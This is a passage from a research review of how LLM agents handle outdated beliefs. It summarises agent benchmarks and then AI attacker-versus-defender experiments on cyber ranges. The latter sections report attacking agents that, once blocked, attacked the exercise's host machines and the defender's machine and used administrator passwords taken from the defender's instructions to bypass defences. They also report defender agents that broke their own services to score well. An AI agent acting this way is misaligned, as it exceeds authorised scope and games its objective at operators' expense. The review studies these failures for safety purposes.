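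How a record expresses uncertainty also matters. In an example from *Belief Memory*, an agent sees a service time out several times and records that the service has failed. If the real cause was a temporary limit on requests, this pessimistic stale belief will keep the agent from using the service after it recovers. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several explanations with probabilities and trying the service again. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for tracking uncertainty. Agents did consistently better with a record of where unseen objects might be than with a record of past observations alone.

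These results apply only partly to credentials and hosts. The accurate list in MAGMA-Bench covered the agent's goals, of which the benchmark had a complete record. A scaffold could query an account system for valid access tokens and give the list to the model, but no program has a complete record of the state of a company's network.

### Rules that can lose their authority

EvoBelief, the system by Wang and colleagues that experiments only when the result could change a decision, keeps two records and leaves the language model unchanged. One record describes the current situation and starts afresh with each task. The other carries over between tasks and holds rules about how the environment works, each specifying the result of an action under certain conditions.

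When a prediction fails, EvoBelief writes a possible rule to explain the failure. The event that prompted the rule doesn't count as evidence for it. The rule can guide decisions only after it has held up in separate tasks, with different objects and in independent tests. If a later observation contradicts the rule, the system first narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule no longer guides decisions but stays on file. The system retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

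In one household task, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug while standing across the room from the fridge. The action had no effect, and the agent used up its 50 permitted decisions without recovering. EvoBelief had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that the agent must stand at the open fridge, so its agent walked over and finished in ten decisions. Across 134 tasks of this kind, EvoBelief's rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%. The gains were smaller, about 11 and 22 points, when agents both with and without the rules had a store of past actions and results. These tasks involve missing or wrong knowledge rather than an environment that changes mid-task.

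A grid game tests how the systems handle change. One of three keys opens a door, and after 20 of the 40 rounds a different key works instead, without any announcement. Because the switch happens between rounds, the history of the current round contains no evidence for the old key. But EvoBelief's stored rule becomes a stale belief, because it was true and earlier rounds relied on it. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate before and after the switch. WorldEvolver is an earlier system that also updates its knowledge when predictions fail.

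| Version of the game | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door takes two steps to open | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Milder control version | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief dropped the old rule when it stopped working, then experimented and learned the new one, as a cure for stale beliefs should. But neither of the other systems got noticeably worse after the switch, so the table contains no example of an agent that learned the old key and kept using it. Although the experiment shows that revisable rules work, it doesn't show that lacking them causes stale beliefs.

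EvoBelief's caution could also be a drawback in real work. It requires evidence from separate tasks, which suits rules that the agent will use many times but not a change that may matter only in the current task, such as a revoked password. A failed experiment is also riskier on a live system, where it could lock an account, than in a grid game, where it wastes a few moves.

### Why a correct record may not be enough

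*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) presents evidence against a purely software explanation. In the study, an agent moves files subject to locks that switch on and off mid-task, and it has to work out from its history which locks are currently on. When an event made one of its earlier notes wrong, an agent that reasoned at that step changed its action accordingly, while one that didn't reason hardly responded.

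Giving the agent an accurate table of the current state did not help as much as letting it reason. This seems to conflict with MAGMA-Bench, where an accurate description helped. A correct record may make reasoning easier without being able to replace it, which could explain both results. The tasks and models also differ, and that may be a simpler explanation.

But reasoning can also mislead an agent. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent followed that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it. A scaffold that carries old reasoning forward could therefore pass on a stale belief that the agent follows despite contrary evidence in its history.

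### Changes the training did not include

Real environments will change in ways that no training set covers. A model that has practised only with revoked passwords might still fail when a folder moves, so training solves the problem only if what the model learns carries over to unfamiliar changes.

The clearest evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained on each kind of altered example separately and found that each mainly fixed the failure it targeted. Training on misleading or corrective tool replies reduced the shortfall in the obsolete-tool test from 45.3 points to 3.2, but the model still recognised only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Training on impossible tasks raised that figure to 99.2% but left a shortfall of 36.5 points in the obsolete-tool test. Some skills did transfer, as training on reworded tool names and descriptions also helped when the tools had to run in a different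 order.

Singh and colleagues tested their retrained Qwen3-8B on TB-Lite, a different collection of tasks. Its score on changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 4.1% with the unpaired set and 5.0% with the paired set, which still left it failing 95% of the time. TB-Lite is hard for a model of this size even without changes, so improvements in adaptation are difficult to detect. AGNI also generated the changes for both training and testing, so even this test measures performance on new tasks more than on new kinds of change. STT-Agent's training and test tasks likewise come from the same pipeline and use the same nine types of change.

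MAGMA-Bench gives a more hopeful result. Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on missions that included interruptions and new instructions but no failed robot actions. The model still kept a substantial share of its successes when actions began to fail. It succeeded in 24% of runs on a type of mission it had never seen, compared with 38% on familiar types. Before fine-tuning, it had succeeded in under 3% of runs even on the shortest missions. However, fine-tuning also taught the model how to operate the robots, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handling of change.

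### From small models to frontier models

The retrained models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the benefit may shrink as models grow. Qwen3-14B scored 24.6% on AGNI's changed tasks after ordinary training and 35.5% after training on the paired set, a gain of 10.9 points. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 18.4 points. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model trained for fewer steps. Still, GPT-5.5 scored 74.5% on the same test, about twice the score of the best retrained small model. It is unknown how much practice GPT-5.5 had already had with changing environments, so these experiments can't show how much more would help it.

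Small models can also match large ones on easy tasks without having learned the same skills. In MAGMA-Bench missions with one robot and no disruptions, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B succeeded 67.6% of the time, and GPT-6.1-SOL, a much stronger OpenAI model, succeeded 73.5% of the time. With two or three robots, Qwen's success rate fell to 11.4%, while GPT's stayed about the same at 74.3%. When interruptions required the agent to resume suspended work, Qwen completed that work in none of 12 cases, and GPT completed it in 12 of 21.

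The case for better software applies more easily to stronger models. In the household tasks, EvoBelief's rules helped GPT-5.4 more than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer can also add a line to the prompt without retraining the model, and in Ye's scheduling test that was enough to get GPT-5.5 to switch tools cleanly.

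## Whether agents fail to notice a change or fail to understand it

In Ye's test, the prompt line that helped GPT-5.5 barely helped MiMo, so the two models were probably failing for different reasons. A remedy has to match the step at which the agent fails. If an agent never notices that its password has stopped working, the scaffold could make it check from time to time. If it sees the failed login but blames the network, it needs to get better at diagnosis, through training or a stronger model. If it knows the password no longer works and still can't finish the job, it lacks a skill and has no stale belief to correct. So which of the three views is right depends partly on which step fails most often, and the studies' findings on that seem to conflict.

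### After an error or an odd result

The most detailed evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who changed their tasks before the run. A judge built on GPT-5.5 read each run turn by turn and marked when the agent recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised its method. On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and found a working revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

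The table below shows where the runs ended. It is calculated from these figures and the two models' success rates, on the assumption that the stages form a strict sequence.

| Outcome of the run | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never recognised the change | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Recognised it but didn't diagnose it | 2.1% | 24.7% |
| Diagnosed it but didn't get past it | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Got past it but still failed the task | 3.0% | 11.6% |
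| Succeeded | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok, the weaker model, failed more runs at diagnosis than at any other stage, which fits the researchers' conclusion that agents often see evidence of a change without working out its cause. The stronger model, GPT-5.5, never recognised the change in about three quarters of its failed runs. When it did recognise the change, it nearly always found the cause.

An agent can also find a fix by chance, without diagnosing the change, but such fixes are less reliable. Grok passed 64% of the time when it revised its method after a diagnosis and 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to work around.

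One task asked for an archive of two log files without folder names, but a planted setting added a folder name to each. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini saw the wrong names, repeated the same command and stopped with the archive still wrong. In another, it suspected an inherited setting, removed it and passed. Stronger models sometimes make the same mistake. In the task with the re-encoded log files, GPT-5.5 found its zero counts suspicious in one run but repeated the search and accepted them. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, however, inspected the raw file and discovered the encoding.

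GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok ran with reasoning off, so the gap between them at diagnosis may partly reflect the settings. The judge also relied on what the agent wrote and did, so it could miss a diagnosis the agent made silently. It was told both the planted change and whether the run had passed, which could have made it more lenient toward successful runs. Retries are easier to judge because they appear in the commands, and they differ in the same direction. The judge found at least one retry in 40.7% of Grok's runs and 9.8% of GPT-5.5's.

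### Telling agents what changed

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with a sentence in the instructions that described the change exactly but gave no advice on handling it. They measured how much of the adaptation gap this closed:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

Here *P*<sub>told</sub> is pass@1 on the changed tasks when the agent knows about the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% on the original tasks, 50% on the changed ones and 78% when told. It has recovered 28 of the 40 points it lost, so *ρ* is 70%. The actual *ρ* averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models.

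This gain measures what agents lose by having to discover the change for themselves. It doesn't show whether they fail to notice the change or fail to understand it, because the sentence supplies both the warning and the cause. The sentence also comes before the agent has made a plan, so the agent has no plan to give up. A mid-task notice might help less, because the agent would already have a plan and a history supporting it.

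Not knowing about the change probably doesn't explain the remaining 28.3% of the gap, unless some agents overlooked the sentence that told them about it. Part of the remainder is probably because the changed tasks were harder, and part may be because agents had trouble finding another method. Even a monitoring system that reported every change perfectly would therefore leave more than a quarter of the gap on these tasks. Real monitoring would usually do worse, since it might detect that a login had failed without identifying the cause.

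### Changes that only lower the results

Many changes produce no error. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when their decisions stop producing good results. In one of its 256 episodes, the agent supervises production in a factory. For each work order, it sees eight numbers and chooses among four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. A hidden rule that uses only three of the numbers determines which action is best. The agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches, and before each batch it can run experiments on made-up cases to see the reward for every action.

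The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One of the three numbers stops mattering, another takes its place, and one of the remaining numbers reverses its effect. The researchers asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, then compared the answers with the true rules using a fixed formula, without a language model as judge.

In 36.3% of the episodes with reports from both before and after the change, the agent described the rule identically in both. GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6% of its episodes, GPT-6-Sol in 21.9% and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 12.1%. Yet the six models that had been doing better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after the change, and all six were still at least 6.9 points below their earlier accuracy in the last two batches.

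An agent that gives the same report before and after the change may still have noticed its results fall, but failed to work out why. It may also never have learned the first rule. GPT-6-Luna named exactly the right three numbers before the change in only 21.1% of episodes, so many of its repeated reports were wrong from the start rather than stale. A different report is also weak evidence that the agent understood the change. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in about two thirds of episodes, but scored only 6.3% on a measure of how much of the real change its two reports captured.

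An agent can detect the change directly by repeating an old experiment, because the same case now gives a different reward. GPT-6-Luna repeated fewer than one experiment per episode on average, while Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about ten. Within most models, the agent also described the change better in episodes where it repeated more experiments. GPT-6-Luna therefore seems to have failed at the first step, because it rarely produced clear evidence of the change.

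Making agents experiment more didn't solve the problem, however. When Wang and colleagues required experiments before every batch, GPT-6-Luna ran about three times as many, but its score for describing the change rose only from 10.0% to 14.0%, and its accuracy on the cases fell slightly. Giving agents more evidence didn't help them describe the change either. The scaffold normally deletes finished cases from the history. When the researchers kept them, accuracy rose by about ten points on average across seven models, but the average score for describing the change fell from 22.6% to 20.7%.

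### Noticing when asked and when acting

An agent may be able to notice a change without looking for one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with long chat histories in which a later fact invalidates an earlier one without an explicit correction. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg. The model answers questions about a finished history, so this tests memory rather than an agent carrying out a task. Still, the earlier belief was true at first, and the history contains the evidence that it no longer holds.

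The benchmark has 400 such conflicts and three probes for each:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for instance whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- Implicit policy adaptation mentions neither fact and asks for something that depends on the new one, such as a commuting plan for the week.

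Some conflicts concern a single fact, such as where the user lives. In others, such as the broken leg example, the later fact undermines the earlier one indirectly, by changing something else.

| Probe | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Premise resistance | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
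| Implicit policy adaptation | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing models and memory systems, at 55.2%. It recognised 92% of the outdated facts in the simpler conflicts when asked directly, but when the question assumed the old fact, it corrected the assumption only 30% of the time. It could evidently work out that the fact had expired, but often didn't unless the question raised the possibility. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time, so marking errors can't explain a difference this large.

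Later scores on the knock-on conflicts are higher. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a Gemini model scored 78% and 70% on two groups of these conflicts with a baseline method, and 91% and 90% with the paper's own memory-management method. The test procedures may differ, but a low score from early 2026 shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, found a similar gap between what agents say when asked and what they do, even when the agents could see that their memory was wrong. In their version of the game FrozenLake, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice and dies if it steps into a hole. Its memory describes each square as safe or dangerous. The researchers then changed some squares and showed the agent the complete current grid alongside the old memory, so a square that the memory described as safe could now be a hole. The next table gives the share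 of runs in which the agent died when it received the grid as text.

| Model | When squares changed | No memory | Old memory | Memory after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before the crossing | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| | During the crossing | 36.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before the crossing | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| | During the crossing | 22.8% | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | Before the crossing | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
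| | During the crossing | 4.8% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Before the crossing | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| | During the crossing | 4.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-4o, an older model, did far worse with an outdated memory than with none. When it died, it had typically taken about eight steps, while a successful crossing took about 14, so it seems to have walked straight into squares described as safe in its memory. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus.

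The last column shows the results when the scaffold first asked the same model to compare the memory with the grid, ten entries at a time, and removed the entries the model judged outdated. GPT-4o scored above 0.91 on this comparison, where 1 means no missed entries and no false alarms. When it had to check all 64 entries at once, its death rate with changes before the crossing fell only to 66.0%. Its failure to use the map was therefore partly a failure to compare the whole memory with the grid, which it could do well in small portions.

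With the outdated entries removed from its memory, GPT-4o still died about as often as it did with no memory. Replacing its judgments about which entries were outdated with perfect ones made no measurable difference. In some runs, it correctly rejected an entry and later stepped into the hole that entry described. These deaths reflect poor planning, since the false claim was no longer in the prompt.

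When shown pictures instead of text, some models did fail to notice changes. GLM-5.1 called a "safe" entry outdated 4.5% of the time when the picture showed a hole there and 5.0% of the time when the square was still safe, so its answers barely depended on the picture. Claude flagged 92.5% of the entries for squares that had become deadly and 1.4% of the entries that were still correct.

### Finding only part of the explanation

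An agent that notices a change must still work out what changed, which is harder. In the factory episode of AdaExploreBench, a slowing production line called for stronger action before the change and weaker action afterwards. GPT-6-Sol correctly identified the number that had started to matter, but still believed that a slowing line called for stronger action. It kept this belief even though it had run two experiments that differed only in how the line was doing, and the results showed the reversed effect. Later it chose the strongest of the four actions for an order on a slowing line, and that action earned the least.

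Across all models, agents found both the replaced number and the reversed effect in only 6.8% of episodes. They found only the replacement in 17.7% and only the reversal in 4.1%. An agent that discovers one part of a change may stop looking for the rest because its results have improved.

*ScrambleToolBench* shows a less harmful form of incomplete understanding, in which agents recover by trial and error. The agent solves five tasks in one session using 28 commands that have meaningless codes for names, so it has to learn what each one does. After each of the first four tasks, seven of the commands exchange names. The agent's history still contains the old mapping, which is now partly stale.

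There is a quick way to find a command that has moved. Suppose the agent calls the code that used to read files, and it now lists network connections. The agent's notes show which code used to list network connections. That code must have a different job now, so it is a sensible one to try next. Because the seven names move in a single loop, repeating this step finds the missing command within six extra calls. Each task needs four commands, so if the agent's notes are complete, the expected number of extra calls is

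$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right)\times 6 \approx 4.25$$

where the bracket is the chance, about 71%, that at least one of the four commands has moved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 23.7 extra actions per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. After discovering that a name had moved, Gemini tried the next name in the loop within three actions 11.0% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random among the names it knew (10.8%). Claude did so 14.1% of the time, only slightly above chance. Even with a saved table of notes, Gemini was not reliably above chance.

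Both models still completed nearly all of their sessions when the swapped names were the only complication. They had accepted that the old names were wrong and looked for the right ones, so missing the shortcut wasn't a failure to drop a stale belief. Their notes also had gaps, because each had identified only about 21 or 22 of the 28 commands before the first swap. Real software updates rarely shuffle names in a loop, so missing this shortcut matters less in practice than the wasted actions suggest.

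Claude's search succeeded more often with more reasoning, completing 60% of sessions at low effort and 100% at high effort, but it followed the loop equally rarely at both. When the researchers added random timeouts and deadlines, Claude completed no sessions, and its calls to outdated names rose from 2.3 to 5.3 per task. A failed call could now mean either that a command had moved or that there was a temporary fault. The same ambiguity made network errors misleading in penetration tests.

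A weaker model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did keep acting on an outdated belief. Its file-search command moved, and the old name began to return empty results. The agent kept calling the old name with different search patterns, reasoning that the file's name might end in a number. It recognized that the search had failed but never identified the command as the cause, a misdiagnosis like that of the travel-booking agent in STT-Arena.

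### Whether visibility explains the disagreement

The tests differ a great deal in how clearly the agent could see the change.

| Test | When the change came | Evidence available to the agent | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI | Before the run | An error or odd output | Two models recognised about 80% of changes, but differed at diagnosis |
| FrozenLake | Before or during the crossing | The current map beside the old memory | Some models followed the memory into holes |
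| ScrambleToolBench | Between tasks in one session | A familiar name runs another command | Strong models recovered through long searches |
| STALE | Between conversations in the history | A later fact that implies the change | The best model usually saw it when asked, but often accepted the old fact otherwise |
| AdaExploreBench | During the run | Lower payoffs and the agent's own experiments | Agents repeated their old description in 36.3% of episodes |

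Part of the disagreement comes from how visible the change is. An error stops the agent's work and gives it a reason to investigate, whereas a drop in payoffs lets the work continue and could easily be bad luck. When a change causes no error, the agent also has to produce much of the evidence through its own actions, so it can fail before there is anything clear to notice.

But clearer evidence doesn't always lead to better adaptation. In FrozenLake, GPT-4o still walked into holes even though the contradiction was complete and in the same prompt. This resembles the belief inertia that *Seeing Isn't Believing* found without any outside change. In AdaExploreBench, the share of identical reports after the same silent changes ranged from 12.1% to 65.6% across models.

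The studies also use different standards for noticing. AGNI counts an agent as recognising a change if it remarks that something is unexpected. AdaExploreBench requires the agent to give a different description of the rule, which takes at least an attempt at diagnosis. Requiring a diagnosis in AGNI too would lower Grok's rate from 80.0% to 55.3%, so the studies' results conflict less than they seem to from the headline figures.

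The most consistent result is that models detect outdated information much better when prompted to check. The prompt was a direct question in STALE and a request to compare ten entries with the map in FrozenLake. This supports the view that the scaffold is part of the problem, because it can ask such questions at set times or whenever results get worse.

Chao and colleagues tested that approach with a memory system that decides, whenever new information arrives, which old entries to retire. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and premise resistance on the simpler conflicts from zero to 78%. But when requests mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, the system applied the new fact in only 32% of the simpler conflicts, less than half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did without the memory system. Although the software had marked the old facts as outdated, the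 model still had to work out what followed from that.

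## What happens when defenders change the network during an attack

A memory system can discard an outdated fact only if it detects that something has changed, and defenders have strong reasons to hide changes from an attacker. They replace passwords, block addresses and repair flaws so that what the attacker knows stops being useful. If stale beliefs are a lasting weakness of language-model agents, they should severely hinder attacking agents, and frequent changes to the network would be an especially good defence. Stale beliefs matter much less if capable agents find another way in.

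When an attacking agent fails after a defender changes the network, it is hard to tell whether the agent was acting on stale beliefs. The defender may have shut it out completely, in which case it could have understood the change and still failed.

### Stale belief or closed door

Suppose a defender cancels the password that an attacking agent has been using, and the agent gets no further. To explain the failure, we need to know whether another route was still open after the change and whether the agent looked for it. If another route was open and the agent kept trying the old password, a stale belief is the likely cause. If the defender had closed every route, the agent would have failed whatever it believed.

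The agent's chance of success after a change can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = w \times s \times c$$

where *w* is the chance that a way to succeed remains, *s* is the chance that the agent searches for it if it exists, and *c* is the chance that the search works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.9. If the defender leaves a way open in 40% of runs and the agent always searches, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. If the defender always leaves a way open but the agent searches in only 40% of runs, it also succeeds 36% of the time. An agent with no stale beliefs and an agent with many can therefore get the same score.

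The log helps, but a retry is weak evidence of a stale belief by itself, because trying an old password again takes little effort and an agent with no other options has almost nothing to lose. The agent must also have relied on the password while it still worked, so a replacement made before the attack began doesn't count.

### New passwords on a company network

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines built for practising attack and defence. Ranges are usually static, meaning that only the attacker changes them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added defender agents that monitor and change the network while another agent attacks it.

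The experiments ran on two professional training networks. One imitates a technology company. The other is a military exercise that imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker, always Claude Opus 4.6, started with a few outward-facing addresses and had to discover everything else. The defender was either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

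| Network | Defender | Length of session | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | 16, including machines outside the original 15 |
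| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus defender replaced all the passwords in the central account system, removed one user's administrator rights and blocked the attacker's address after detecting thousands of password guesses. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the password changes. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found an administrator's new password in its records and used it to take control of the network's accounts.

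The attacker looked for a way that would still succeed and found one. An agent stuck on old passwords would not have done this. However, the run doesn't show an agent giving up a stale belief, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't say when the defender changed the passwords or whether the attacker had used any of the old ones. The defender could have finished changing them during its head start, in which case the attacker had no stale belief to give up.

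The defence seems to have slowed the attacker, but it is unclear by how much. The attacker ended with 6 hosts instead of 11, but one of the two undefended sessions also ended with 6, because the workstations crashed. The defended session lasted about three times as long as the better undefended one, but most of it came after the decisive step, when the attacker used the new administrator password about four and a half hours in. Against alias2-mini, which changed no passwords, the attacker reached the same step after 1 hour and 44 minutes. This comparison suggests that the stronger defence delayed the attacker by a little under three hours, though each figure comes from a single run.

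Forgetting may explain some of the remaining time, because a twelve-hour session was long enough for the agent to lose information. In sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold condensed the history and lost passwords and notes about hosts. The agent then rescanned machines and retried routes it had already finished with. The researchers had the agent save its findings to files, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

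### The military network

On the military network, the Opus defender tightened the firewalls during its head start. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the first scan, and within another 16 minutes it had blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers. It changed no passwords. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block but took no hosts, and the researchers ended the session after a long period of inactivity.

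The attacker seems to have understood what had happened. It tried to disguise where its traffic came from, which makes sense only if it suspected that the defender was blocking its address in particular. Many weaker agents would have taken the same silence for a dead host, as with the misleading login errors in the penetration tests. The attacker also reached a login prompt through a remote-access service that the defender had overlooked, but it had no valid password. The other weaknesses the defender had left were deeper in the network, where the attacker couldn't reach them. The attack seems to have failed because the defender had closed all or nearly all the ways in, even though the attacker searched for another.

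The defence also had less to prevent than the totals suggest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the attacker as going from taking all hosts to taking none, but without a defender it needed about 48 hours of attacks, over several sessions, to take every host. The shortest undefended session lasted just over four hours and took three hosts. In seven hours, an undefended attacker might have taken between three and eight hosts.

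The alias2-mini session suggests that the network's existing protections did much to stop the attacker. This defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls and monitored the wrong part of the network, so it changed almost nothing in the attacker's path. The attacker still took no hosts, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on guessing them. The researchers ended the session for "prolonged idle cycling". An agent can evidently cycle without progress for hours on a network that has barely changed, so such cycling isn't a sign of a stale belief.

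### Hosts that nobody could reach

The most dramatic results come from 60-minute sessions on MHBench, an open platform for simulated networks. Every machine held a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves the attacker took full control of that machine. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | 6-host network | 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
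| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender managing all machines | 0 | 0 |

On the 30-host network, the defenders got their scores of zero by blocking nearly all traffic, which made every server unreachable and would have halted a real company's business. Their instructions were to keep services running, but the score counted only flags.

The defenders also made their main changes early, when the attacker had probably learned little that could become stale. On the 6-host network, they finished these changes within 3 to 15 minutes, whereas without defenders the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first flag.

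The weaker defence is more informative about adaptation because it left routes open, which the attacker found. On the 6-host network, a defender protected one of two web servers with the same flaw. The attacker went in through the other and still captured four flags, but took 38 or 53 minutes to get the first, depending on the defender model, instead of 29. On the 30-host network, one defender cut off its web server so thoroughly that it locked itself out. The attacker lost that server and one machine behind it, but captured 18 flags elsewhere.

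Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in summary that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker took 6 hosts with a defender and 11 without. The range leaves out the single-machine defences, against which the attacker captured 60 to 70% of the flags. It also leaves out alias2-mini's defence of the company network, which saved no hosts. They also say that the attacker's success on the 30-host network fell from 100% to zero, but the undefended attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags, or 67%.

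An earlier set of contests supports the suspicion that results depend heavily on whether defenders are allowed to break their own services. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran attacking and defending agents in 23 live contests. Defenders repaired flaws in 54.3% of cases when they had no other conditions to meet, and attackers gained entry in 28.3%. The defenders' advantage disappeared once they also had to keep their services running. An attacker usually has more ways left to succeed against a working service, so contests that require defenders to keep services running are better tests of whether agents look for those ways.

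The defenders also had trouble with changes they made themselves. Four hours into the company session, alias2-mini turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way to log in, and lost all access for the rest of the exercise. It seems to have assumed that it would still be able to log in afterwards, which is a form of assumed access. The researchers don't describe what the agent did after being locked out.

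### What blocked attackers tried next

During development, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues often saw an attacker that couldn't reach its targets start attacking the computers that hosted the exercise, the network used to manage them and the defender's own machine. An agent fixed on its old plan would be expected to keep repeating it instead. In one session, the attacker and the defender shared a computer, and the attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to bypass the defences. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines and told the attacker which systems were off limits.

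If anything, these agents searched too widely. This may be a more serious problem for operators than looping, because an agent that loses its permitted route may take one that nobody authorised.

The scaffold probably explains some of this flexibility. The attacker had standing instructions to analyse a failure before trying again, switch methods after a second failure, and survey the network again after a third. Ye's scheduling test showed that a single line of this kind can help some models considerably. We can't tell how often Opus 4.6 would have repeated itself without these instructions, because there was no comparison run that left them out.

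The inactivity on the military network is also harder to interpret because the attacking agent had instructions to stop work and lie low if it thought the defender had detected it. In long sessions, it also sometimes stopped to wait for a human until the operator told it to continue. An agent that does nothing for an hour may have run out of ideas, but it may also be lying low as instructed or waiting for the operator.

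### Requests that continued after a cut-off

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) provides direct evidence of agents reusing a credential after losing access. Ghifiardi built a small practice service with invented records that anyone with a valid key could export. In an early version, one page leaked a real key. Later versions replaced it with a planted key that opened nothing. Any agent that used the planted key lost access to the whole service for 15 minutes, whatever other key it had.

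In one session, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters. Three of the attackers tried a planted key, and the service cut them off between 39 and 59 seconds after showing it to them. They then made 58 more requests, all of which the service refused. In some of these, they tried the key again minutes after the cut-off. Each agent could make at most 40 calls, so the refused requests used nearly half of the three agents' combined allowance.

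These requests are only partly an example of stale belief. The planted key had never opened the records, so the belief that it would was false from the start. But the service had been answering these agents until the mid-task cut-off, and they kept sending requests as if it still might. Ghifiardi doesn't describe how the agents interpreted the refusals. They may have thought that the key was wrong, that the service had a fault, or that they would succeed if they kept trying.

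The agents also lost nothing by persisting, because no other key would have worked during the 15-minute cut-off. Retrying occasionally was sensible, since the cut-off was temporary and the agents could only find out that it had ended by sending another request. All of the agents' 90 attempts to export records in that session went to an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed even without any defence.

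In a larger experiment in the same study, Ghifiardi ran a 4-billion-parameter model 20 times in each of three versions of the service. The model exported the records in all 20 runs when the page leaked a real key, and in none when Ghifiardi had removed the leak or replaced it with the planted key. Ghifiardi made both changes before the runs began. The trap identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 runs, but it prevented no more exports than removing the leak did.

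In another session, the trap caught a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the planted key, chose that one instead and lost its access. Telling agents to trust new information over old helps against stale beliefs, but in a network that contains traps it would also make them more likely to replace a true belief with a false one, as this agent did.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and the agents had small budgets. The result shows that some agents keep trying to connect after being cut off, which is consistent with the view that such failures become less common as models become more capable.

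### Attacks that stop working between rounds

The CyberArena tournament comes closer to testing strong models on changes that leave some routes open. Researchers from UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz and other institutions ran 466 valid matches between 12 model-scaffold combinations, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, 2026). In each match, two agents defend their own copy of a service while attacking the other's.

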